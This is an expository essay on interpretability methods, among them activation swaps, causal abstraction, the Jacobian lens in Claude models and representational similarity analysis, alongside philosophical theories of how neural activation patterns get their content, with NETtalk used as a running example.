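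Even a swap that has exactly the predicted effect can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it may work by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", a route to the output that is normally idle. A network with three hidden units can illustrate this. Its task is to output the number x that it receives. Units 1 and 3 both hold x, unit 2 is always 0, and

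output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 has no effect on the output, which comes entirely from unit 3. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, and we swap activations along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), midway between units 1 and 2.

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| source | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| base after the swap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

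The output changes from 1 to 3, as it should if this direction carried x. But the swap used the information in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which is never active in normal operation. One way to expose the illusion is to swap each unit separately, which would leave the output at 1.

Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that this doesn't make every such direction spurious. As *Parasite Features* summarises their argument, a direction that the network uses may lie partly along directions with no effect on the output, so finding such a component is not enough to reject the direction. Makelov and colleagues don't reject swapping, but they ask for additional evidence that the network uses the direction.

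### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers use swaps to test a hypothesis about the whole computation. They write down an algorithm with an intermediate step and look for activations that correspond to it. If the match is correct, swapping those activations between two inputs should change the network's output in the same way that swapping the intermediate value changes the algorithm's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

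Because the relevant activations are usually spread across units, researchers train a map that converts the pattern into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. In most studies the map is linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be nonlinear, then under certain assumptions any network can match any algorithm for its task.

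The result assumes, among other things, that every input has its own activation pattern and that every layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output. After a swap, the coordinates contain part of the information from each of the two inputs. A flexible enough map can convert that combination into whatever pattern makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In that case, the map computes the answer, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinguishable and the outputs reachable.

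Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a non-linear map, a network with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate step recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. With non-linear maps, models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly, even though they could not do the task at all.

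The best defence of causal abstraction is to limit the maps it allows. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the non-linear maps could also be simpler after more training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends linear maps as plausible, because later parts of a system can easily read information available to a linear decoder. It had no example of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have learned such codes. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the required map could be learned from limited data or would work for new inputs. This concession is smaller than it may seem, because they measured their matches on examples kept out of training.

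Linear maps can produce false matches too, as Sutter and a partly different team showed a year later in *Parasite Features*. A language model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and an unrelated direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping "woman" for "man" makes the model prefer "are" to "is". The researchers found a map that produced this effect in Pythia-1b, even though neither English nor the model follows a rule linking gender to verb number.

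A more worrying example tested an algorithm that other researchers had considered plausible, in which Llama 3.1 8B adds by carrying a one from the units to the tens, as a person would. If the model does this, replacing its "carry" value for 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 91 to 81. A slightly extended linear map could produce such changes. However, removing the two dimensions the map found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the removal. Still, controlling the answer through these dimensions did not mean that the model needed them to add.

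### Unspoken words in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combined decoding with intervention in several of Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some later point. The model updates each token's activation pattern h from layer to layer. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in h would affect the final layer's patterns at that token and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

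J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

If u is the vector of output weights for a word, the word's score is approximately

score = u · (J h)

The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Unlike an ordinary probe, it needs no labelled examples of the property it is meant to detect. Its directions are also not trained to make a particular swap succeed, so it is less able than a learned map to join unrelated directions.

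One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers estimated how much of the "spider" direction (s) and the "ant" direction (a) the pattern contained and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + (a − s)v_spider + (s − a)v_ant

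The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. On 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the replacement came from the same category as the original, the prediction was a specific answer that confusing the model would not normally produce.

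The "ant" direction might have worked because it also contained some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers' own directions at various depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. We would expect this if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

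They also compared the lens with a more conventional way of finding a concept. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they averaged the activation patterns from prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a part made from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

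| What they swapped, on 90 prompts | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| original lens directions | 60% |
| lens part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| remainder | 28% |
| remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

Most of what distinguished the concept in the activations therefore had little effect on the answer by itself. The remainder worked in 28% of cases mainly because later layers used it to change the lens directions. Holding those directions fixed blocked this route. An investigator who judged directions by how much variance they explained would have picked the wrong part. Holding one route fixed while changing another also addresses the problem of alternative pathways more directly than a single swap.

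Another experiment separated what the lens could read from what the model used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named, with several tasks for each one. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in every task. The researchers then swapped the directions for Spanish and French across the words of the question.

| Task | After the swap |
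|---|---|
| name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| continue the passage | still fluent Spanish |
| say whether the passage changes language partway through | still correct |

The model must have some information about the language in order to continue in Spanish. But it didn't depend on the direction that the lens decoded as "Spanish", even though that direction was active. The model therefore used the same feature for some tasks and not for others, so evidence that it uses a direction for one task doesn't show that it uses that direction for another.

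The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, the predicted answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, but also made the patterns more likely to fall outside their normal range. The single-token limit may explain some of the failures. Number words did worst. The model may not use the lens directions for small numbers, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find, and the failed swaps don't show which.

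The main experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that these directions work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access, but the swap results don't depend on that interpretation.

The lens can also miss information that a model is using. In a test with 11 passages, Sonnet 4.5 continued each text and broke the lines at about the right length, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. The lens showed almost no numbers during this task, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

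## Whether two networks share a content

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a Claude model uses directions specific to that model. In another model, the directions for the same words would be different lists of numbers, perhaps of a different length. Yet we often say that different systems represent the same thing, as when two people both think of a spider or two NETtalk networks both distinguish vowels from consonants. If such descriptions are true, the systems' states have something in common. The weights and individual hidden units differed between NETtalk networks, but the tree of distances between average activation patterns was largely the same.

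### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that relations of this kind give a pattern its content. On his view, which critics named state-space semantics, a pattern's content depends on its position relative to the other patterns in the same state space, and patterns that lie close together have similar contents. One of his illustrations is a space for faces in which each axis is a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width. He drew three axes but thought that people's space for faces probably has at least twenty.

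On this view, distances in a shared space would explain three psychological findings listed in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998). People largely agree about which things are similar, they identify a word faster just after a related one, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland had not explained what it is for two people to share a space. On his theory, two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space. For two spaces to be the same, they need the same axes, and in a space of meanings that requires axes with the same meaning. The theory therefore relies on the sameness of meaning it was meant to explain. The difficulty is easy to see with NETtalk, since one network may have 80 axes and another 120.

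They also argued that the view leads to an intolerable form of holism. If each content depends on its relations to all the others, what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". Two people who differ about anything would then share no contents, which would make communication and language learning impossible.

### Comparing lists of distances

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a content depends on its relations to other contents, but deny that this prevents comparison between networks. If the distances between activation patterns carry the content, two networks represent their inputs in the same way when those distances match, even if their axes differ in meaning and number. Laakso and Cottrell run the same inputs through both networks, calculate the Euclidean distance between every two hidden patterns within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances, without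 comparing individual units across the networks. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries.

In a small example with invented numbers, three networks respond to three colours. The second network is the first with its two units swapped. We get the third by rotating the first network's patterns by about 53 degrees and shifting them to keep every activation between 0 and 1, so a pattern (x, y) becomes (0.6x − 0.8y + 0.3, 0.8x + 0.6y).

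| Network | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| 2, units exchanged | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6) |
| 3, rotated and shifted | (0.34, 0.22) | (0.10, 0.40) | (0.58, 0.54) |

In the third network, the distance between red and orange is

√((0.34 − 0.10)² + (0.22 − 0.40)²) = √(0.0576 + 0.0324) = 0.3

which is also the distance in the other two. All three networks have red and blue 0.4 apart and orange and blue 0.5 apart, so every pair of networks has a correlation of 1. Someone who read single units would see a difference. The first unit of network 1 has the same activation for red and orange and a higher one for blue, so it looks like a blue detector, but neither unit of network 3 behaves like this. Adding a third unit with a constant activation of 0.5 to any of the networks would leave the distances as they are.

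The correlation is also unaffected by overall scale, which Laakso and Cottrell count as an advantage. They don't mention that it is also unaffected by adding a constant to every distance. A fourth network with distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 would have a correlation of 1 with the others, because its distances are theirs plus 0.5. But its three patterns would form a nearly equilateral triangle, while those of the others form a right-angled one. A perfect correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks have the same geometry.

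### Networks that name colours

To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of how much light it reflected across the visible spectrum. They encoded the samples differently for different networks, and compared these encodings to the sense organs of different species.

| Encoding | Input units | What the units hold |
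|---|---|---|
| real | 12 | twelve of the measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| binary | 96 | the same twelve as eight-digit binary numbers |
| gaussian | 60 | the same twelve, each as a bump of activity over five units |
| sequential | 3 | the three digits of the sample's number in the list |

The sequential encoding contains no measurements of light, but a network can still learn from it because the list was sorted by colour, with all the reds first. Every network had one output unit per colour and, in the first experiment, three hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, each starting from different random weights.

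The second experiment used only the sequential encoding and a version of the real encoding with all 61 measurements, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| Hidden layers compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| first experiment, same encoding | above 0.87 |
| first experiment, between real, binary and gaussian | above 0.8 |
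| second experiment, same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| second experiment, real with sequential | about 0.3 |

The hidden layers were not copies of the inputs. In the second experiment, the distances between hidden-layer activation patterns had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the distances between the real inputs, and 0.33 with the distances between the sequential inputs. Laakso and Cottrell conclude that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways.

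The results support the claim about numbers of neurons better than the claim about sense organs. The real and gaussian encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. Only the sequential encoding differed sharply from the others. Networks trained on it had correlations with the rest that were "somewhat lower" than 0.8 in the first experiment and about 0.3 in the second. Laakso and Cottrell think the drop is most likely due to the shorter training in the second experiment, but that training was enough to produce correlations above 0.9 between networks that shared an encoding.

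High correlations are also easier to get than they seem. All the networks had to give the same answer for every red sample, which pushes the patterns for reds together and away from the rest. Suppose that two networks do this perfectly, so that samples of the same colour are 0 apart, and that samples of different colours are 1 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the networks arrange the five colours in completely unrelated ways. With five equally common colours, a fifth of the pairs have the same colour, and the expected correlation is roughly

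r = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.16 / 0.192 = 0.83

A correlation above 0.8 could therefore arise just because both networks separate the five colours, so it doesn't establish that both place purple nearer to blue than to green. Verschure complained that NETtalk's groups came from the targets its designers had chosen, and the same complaint applies here.

A better test would compare how networks arrange the categories. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to do this and applied it to a wide range of networks. Networks that recognised faces could arrange the same faces differently, and some arrangements had little to do with how similar the faces look. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements, which matched the structure of people's colour judgments. Townsend takes the colour results as support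 for views like Churchland's. Together, the face and colour results suggest that whether networks share a geometry depends on the task. Colours have a natural order in the light itself, but telling people apart may not require placing one person's face near another's.

### Fodor and Lepore's answer

Churchland welcomed the method as "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question. They distinguish neural spaces, whose axes are neurons or units, from semantic spaces, whose axes are properties such as hardness or redness. A position in a neural space is a set of activation levels, while a position in a semantic space describes something, for instance as hard, black and heavy. Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces, but the challenge concerned semantic ones. Fodor and Lepore point out that Churchland's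 drawings switch between the two. The axes of his face space are properties of faces, but the axes in another of his diagrams are labeled with the names of neurons.

To get from a neural space to a space of contents, Churchland would need to show that states with matching positions in two neural spaces also match in content. Fodor and Lepore argue that physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical, doesn't establish this. Physicalism may imply that two brains in exactly the same kind of state have the same thoughts, but it doesn't imply this about states that merely correspond under some mapping between brains of different sizes.

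They also give a counterexample. One person's concept of a rock has a position on three axes, hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another person puts rocks in the same place on those axes, but also has an axis for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but few people would say that the two have a similar concept of a rock.

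This works against the claim that concepts match whenever one space fits inside another, which is how Fodor and Lepore read Churchland. It is less effective against correlating distances. Suppose that on the three shared axes a rock is 0.3 from a brick and 0.7 from a turtle, and that the second person rates a rock's animacy at 0.9, a turtle's at 0.5 and a brick's at 0. With the fourth axis, the distances become

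rock to brick: √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95

rock to turtle: √(0.7² + 0.4²) = 0.81

The rock is now closer to the turtle than to the brick. Comparing distances would reveal the difference only if the investigator had included turtles, or something else that differs in animacy, among the test items.

Fodor and Lepore have other examples that are harder to answer. Someone who has never heard of Guadalajara has no view about its distance from Nebraska, and the geometry doesn't determine how much this matters to their concept of Nebraska. Laakso and Cottrell's networks do little to answer such examples, because they all learned the same five names from the same samples. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that a defender of Churchland can't rely on these simulations, because they can't meet the objection from people's different histories.

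Even a correct measure of similarity might not serve as a theory of content. Fodor and Lepore observe that being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a man in a coma. A landscape with a tiger may closely resemble one without, yet an animal needs to tell them apart. Similarly, two colour networks might have a correlation of 0.93 but differ in whether they classify a particular sample as red. If content includes what would make a state correct, similar geometry doesn't establish that the two networks are right in the same cases.

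### Three phonemes and an exchange of labels

Another difficulty remains even when the distances match exactly. NETtalk's output code represents /b/ as labial, stop and voiced, /k/ as velar and stop, and /t/ as alveolar and stop. The distance between two codes is the square root of the number of units on which they differ.

| Pair | Units that differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| /b/ and /k/ | 3 | 1.73 |
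| /b/ and /t/ | 3 | 1.73 |
| /k/ and /t/ | 2 | 1.41 |

The three codes form an isosceles triangle with /b/ at the apex. Swapping the labels /k/ and /t/ changes none of the distances, so someone with only the distances could identify /b/ but could not tell /k/ from /t/.

Larger sets can have the same problem. The codes for /p/, /b/, /k/ and /g/ form a rectangle, with voicing along one side and place in the mouth along the other. If we exchange /p/ with /b/ and /k/ with /g/, all six distances stay the same, even though every voiced sound now has an unvoiced label and every unvoiced sound has a voiced one. Adding /m/, which is labial, nasal and voiced, removes the ambiguity, because its code is 1.41 from the code for /b/ and 1.73 from the code for /p/. A large, irregular set will usually have few or no exchanges that preserve all the distances.

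Laakso and Cottrell avoid the problem by labelling each pattern with the input that caused it. They compare the pattern for sample 34 in one network with the pattern for sample 34 in the other, so it is always clear which points correspond. The match therefore depends on the causal link from sample to pattern as well as on distances. Fodor and Lepore make a related point about the axes of a semantic space. As they understand him, Churchland thinks an axis for redness gets its meaning from causal relations with red things. They ask why the concept of a dog can't likewise get its meaning from causal relations with dogs. If it can, its position in the space isn't needed to explain its content.

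### From networks to brains

Neuroscientists had a practical version of the same problem. A model of vision may have thousands of units and a brain scan thousands of measuring points, but nobody knows which unit corresponds to which point. In *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a solution that keeps the core of Laakso and Cottrell's method. An investigator shows both systems the same stimuli and calculates how much each system's responses to every pair of stimuli differ. Each system's results form a table with one row and one column per stimulus, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The investigator then correlates the two tables.

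The tables can be built from almost any response to the stimuli, including activity in a region of a monkey's brain or one layer of a network, or people's ratings of how similar two pictures look. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* relates the method to decoding. A linear probe measures the patterns along a single direction, while the full table of distances reflects the information available along every direction, if the measurement noise is equal in all of them. The table doesn't show which of this information the system uses, so the limits of probing apply here too.

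Investigators also have to choose a measure, and the choice matters as much here as in cluster analysis. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with competing methods. Machine learning researchers mostly use centred kernel alignment, which also compares how two systems arrange their responses. Five years after representational similarity analysis appeared, Kriegeskorte and Kievit's *Representational geometry* (2013) still described linking neuronal activity to representational content as a challenging problem.

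### One bright pixel

Two systems can have the same geometry while responding to different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. They added a single pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the image's category. Networks trained on these images learned to classify them by the pixel alone, and could no longer do the task when the researchers removed it.

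The researchers also varied the distances between the pixel positions for different categories. In one condition, categories with similar patterns in a normally trained network had nearby pixels. In a second, the distances were unrelated to those similarities, and in a third, they went against them. All the networks learned the same kind of trick, and only the arrangement of the pixels differed. On images with the pixel, the networks from the first condition were the most similar to normal networks, and those from the third were the least similar.

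The three-colour example shows why this works. Suppose one network recognises cats, dogs and cars by their shapes, and its patterns for them are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 apart. A network that recorded only a pixel's position would have the same table of distances if the three pixel positions were 3, 4 and 5 millimetres apart.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. On images with a favourably placed pixel, the networks that relied on it matched the recordings about as well as normally trained networks did. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), though this does not prove the two were equal. When the researchers compared individual images instead of category averages, the pixel networks matched the recordings better than the normal ones. A similar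 experiment with human brain data also found no significant difference between normal networks and those that relied on a favourably placed pixel.

On images without the pixel, the pixel networks scored poorly in every condition. An investigator who tested both kinds of image would therefore discover that the networks relied on the pixel. But, as with the letter s in the probe for voicing, choosing the right test items requires having already thought of the alternative explanation. A supporter of Churchland could insist that matching geometry makes the contents the same, whatever causes the patterns. The networks would then represent the same categories as the monkeys while responding only to the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues see this as an unwelcome consequence of treating content holistically, and think that Fodor and Lepore's objections to Churchland also apply to the newer method.

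### The same answers from a different geometry

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2025), a review, asks whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour. Two networks with identical hidden layers can behave differently if their output weights differ, and one could output "blue" wherever the other outputs "red". Networks with different representations can also behave identically. If the hidden units of the first colour network in the earlier table are linear or use a rectifier, multiplying a unit's summed input by 4 also multiplies its activation by 4. We can then multiply the second unit's incoming weights and threshold by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4. Every output stays the same for every input, but the distances between hidden activation patterns change.

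| Pair | Original distance | After rescaling one unit |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| red and blue | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| orange and blue | 0.5 | 1.26 |

The correlation between the two lists is 0.07. By Laakso and Cottrell's measure, these networks have almost nothing in common, although no test of their behaviour could distinguish them.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends. They analysed networks with two layers of weights and linear units, which are simple enough to solve exactly, and ran simulations with nonlinear ones. They found that networks could compute different functions with similar representations, or the same function with different representations. Networks needed a task-specific representation to tolerate noise in their weights, but not to perform well on new inputs or to tolerate noise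 in the inputs.

The rescaled network suggests why. Its second unit has an activation of 1.6 for orange, up from 0.4, so an error of 0.1 in one of that unit's outgoing weights now changes an output by 0.16 instead of 0.04. Errors in its incoming weights matter less than before, so the network tolerates errors in the two sets of weights better under some scalings than others. Fewer scalings are therefore suitable for a network that has to work despite such errors. This may partly explain why the three NETtalk networks agreed, since a NETtalk network tolerated random changes to all its weights. However, NETtalk's units are not linear, and its shared output code alone may explain the agreement.

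In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues raise a problem for comparing networks even when their geometry is stable. A network may compute a simple feature and a complicated one equally well, while the simple one accounts for far more of the variation in its activation patterns. Distances between patterns then mostly reflect the simple feature, so two networks that share it could look alike even if only one of them computes the complicated feature. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked like this could add two numbers correctly while its internal states showed no recognisable relation to either number.

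### Whether large models converge

Since geometry can vary so much between networks that behave alike, any agreement between independently trained models needs an explanation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) explained it by arguing that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced their training data. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They left open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

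In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) used the common structure to train a system that translates one text model's vectors into another's, without telling it which vectors came from the same text. It succeeded for several pairs of models. Laakso and Cottrell had needed labels to pair the points, but this system used only the arrangement of the points. The result fits our example of adding /m/ to the rectangle of phonemes, since a large, irregular set of patterns leaves few ways to exchange labels. The models in each pair had both learned from human text, so their vectors had similar arrangements.

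*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from the measures, whose scores tend to rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. The researchers corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the pairing between the two models' inputs and checking how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Vision and language models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Churchland's theory and Laakso and Cottrell's method both depend on distances, so matching neighbours alone would support only a weaker version of either.

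## What makes a pattern stand for a speech sound

Even if the distances between activation patterns matched perfectly across two networks, we would still not know what the patterns represented. We can also ask what the patterns represent in a single network, in its output layer as well as its hidden layer.

### Lamps instead of a synthesiser

Suppose someone disconnects NETtalk from its speech synthesiser and wires its 26 output units to 26 lamps. They also replace the input text with strings of beads in 29 colours, one for each letter, punctuation mark or boundary. As the beads move through the seven-place window, the lamps flash. The weights, the activations, the distances between hidden patterns and the results of any intervention all stay the same. But when the voiced unit reaches 0.9, it only lights a lamp, and it is hard to see what the network could be wrong about.

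The weights and activations therefore don't make the outputs about sounds by themselves, but other facts might. The real NETtalk reads text and drives a synthesiser, and even the lamp version has weights that came from training on phonemes. A random number generator could in principle produce the same 18,629 weights without that history. Shea mentions a similar case, the philosopher Donald Davidson's "swampman", an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by accident. Davidson argued that the copy would have no thoughts because it lacked the right history.

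Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, separates the question of why a state has any meaning from the question of why it has one particular meaning. With the lamps, the outputs might have lost their meaning or gained a new one. Cummins sorts theories of content into four kinds, based on similarity, covariance (what a state varies with), adaptational role (what it is for) and functional role. On a functional-role theory, a state's content depends on its causes and effects within the system. If only causes and effects inside the network count, the theory can't distinguish outputs that stand for phonemes from outputs that stand for lamps, because nothing inside the network has changed.

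### Four readings of the vowel cluster

The hidden layer is harder to interpret because its designers never said what its patterns should mean. The main division in NETtalk's tree separated vowels from consonants, but a pattern on the vowel side could have at least four meanings. It could mean that the middle letter stands for a vowel sound, that the letter is a, e, i, o or u, or that the sound needs the tongue position of a vowel. It could also be a command to the next layer to switch on the units for vowel height and stress.

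Suppose the patterns for three particular letters all fell in the vowel cluster. The table shows whether each would be correct.

| Reading | a in "gave" | final e in "gave" | y in "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| vowel sound | correct | wrong | correct |
| one of a, e, i, o, u | correct | correct | wrong |
| vowel's tongue position | correct | wrong | correct |
| command to the output units | right command | wrong command | right command |

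The silent e and the y distinguish the letter reading from the others. No word distinguishes "vowel sound" from "vowel's tongue position", because speakers make vowels by positioning the tongue. The command reading differs in another way, since a command can't be false, even if it is the wrong one to give.

### Interpreters and mappings

The view that a pattern means whatever its interpreters take it to mean works for the output layer but works badly for the hidden layer. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had to interpret the output patterns before they could train the network. They named the vowel group in the hidden layer only after training, and the name had no effect on the network. If the name fixed the content, another investigator could make the same group about tongues by relabelling the diagram, and no experiment could count against either interpretation.

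Cummins's own proposal constrains the interpreter more. An adding machine represents numbers because its keys and displays can be mapped to numbers so that the display always shows the sum. Similarly, if we map NETtalk's input patterns to letters and its output patterns to phonemes, the network comes close to computing English pronunciation. When it gives "thesis" the voiced "th" of "these", the output is an error because it departs from that function.

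The network fits English pronunciation less well than it fits the function that lists exactly what it does, including the voiced "th" in "thesis". Relative to that second function, it never makes a mistake. We therefore need a reason to prefer English pronunciation, and the obvious one is that people built NETtalk to read English aloud. The mapping to phonemes also still exists when the outputs drive lamps. Cummins can accept this, since he treats representation as relative to the function a theorist is trying to explain, but it means we can't use the mapping to determine what the lamp network is about. An investigator could compare the sound and letter readings of the vowel cluster, because they would fit the silent e differently, but the sound and tongue readings would fit every word equally well.

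### What the pattern carries information about

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske based his account of content on information. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1.

NETtalk often confused the two "th" sounds. Suppose that when the network gives the voiced "th", the correct sound is voiced 90 times out of 100 and unvoiced the other 10. The probability of voicing is then 0.9 rather than 1, so the output doesn't carry the information that the sound is voiced. It does carry the information that the sound is one "th" or the other. If the output's content were simply the information it carries, the output would never be wrong, even when the network gives the voiced "th" for "thesis", which starts with the unvoiced one.

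Dretske proposed that the information a signal carries during a learning period fixes its content, so later uses can be mistaken. NETtalk has an unusually clear learning period, but this makes the proposal look worse. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that the network learned early to tell vowels from consonants, but at first gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. At that stage, its outputs carried less information about particular sounds than they did after training. Only the training targets were reliable, and the designers supplied them. Shea raises a related objection to restricting content to the training samples, because the modeller chose them.

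Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution. The network mistakenly produces the voiced "th" for "thesis" only because it produces that sound for words like "these". Without the link from "these" to that output, it would not make the mistake, but the link doesn't depend on the mistake. Fodor takes this one-way dependence to show that the output is about the voiced sound. Shea agrees that the dependence may well exist in a trained network. He objects that it exists because someone trained the network to produce that output for voiced sounds, so it can't replace the modeller's intentions as an explanation.

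The information a pattern carries is no better a guide to whether the vowel cluster stands for spelling or tongue position. Rosenberg's letter counts showed that the two are correlated in English, so a pattern that carries information about one will usually carry some about the other.

### What the pattern is for

Ruth Millikan's theory explains what a representation is about in terms of its function. Cummins illustrates it with the dance honeybees use to direct each other to flowers. The direction of the dance correlates with the presence of flowers, but it may correlate just as well with the absence of an insecticide cloud. On this theory, the dance is about flowers because bees have kept dancing and responding to dances thanks to the times when the response led them to food, even if those times were infrequent.

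In NETtalk, training takes the place of natural selection. Backpropagation shaped the weights into the voiced unit by reducing its error on sounds like /b/, /d/ and the "th" of "these". Those weights are explained by the unit's activation matching the voicing of the sound. High activation for the unvoiced "th" of "thesis" lacks that match, so it counts as an error on this theory, whether the network confuses the two sounds 10% or even 60% of the time.

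The way later units use the patterns in the vowel cluster also helps show what those patterns stand for. These units include the ones for vowel height and stress. During training, switching them on reduced the error when the letter stood for a vowel sound and increased it when the letter was a silent e, which favours the view that the patterns stand for the vowel sound rather than the letter. The patterns may be commands as well as representations of sounds, just as the bees' dance both indicates where the flowers are and sends other bees there. They could still stand for tongue positions rather than sounds, because training rewarded the network in exactly the same cases under either description.

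The theory gives different answers for networks with identical weights. If someone attaches the lamps after training, the outputs are still about sounds, just as a bee's dance keeps its content when the hive is empty. The network whose weights came from a random number generator has no functions, so its outputs are about nothing. If someone had trained a network on beads and lamps from the start, its outputs would be about patterns of light. People who think a system's present state should determine its content will dislike these results, but the network's history gives us the standard for calling the "thesis" output wrong.

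### Resemblance between patterns and sounds

O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, base content on resemblance. A set of activation patterns can resemble a set of colours if the relations between the patterns preserve some of the relations between the colours, even though the pattern for red isn't itself red. Similarly, differences in the height of a thermometer's mercury column correspond to differences in temperature, although the height itself is nothing like heat.

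They think this explains how hidden patterns represent, but not how the patterns' contents could guide the computation, since the weights produce the patterns. They therefore looked for a resemblance in the weights. Using Laakso and Cottrell's colour task, they first trained 20 networks and compared the hidden-layer weights of every pair. The 190 correlations were scattered around zero, so the weights had no simple relation across networks. They then trained networks with three hidden units on about 25 light spectra each for red, green and blue. In a typical network, the profile of the 61 weights into one hidden unit was shaped much like the average red spectrum, and the weights into the other two units matched the average green and blue spectra.

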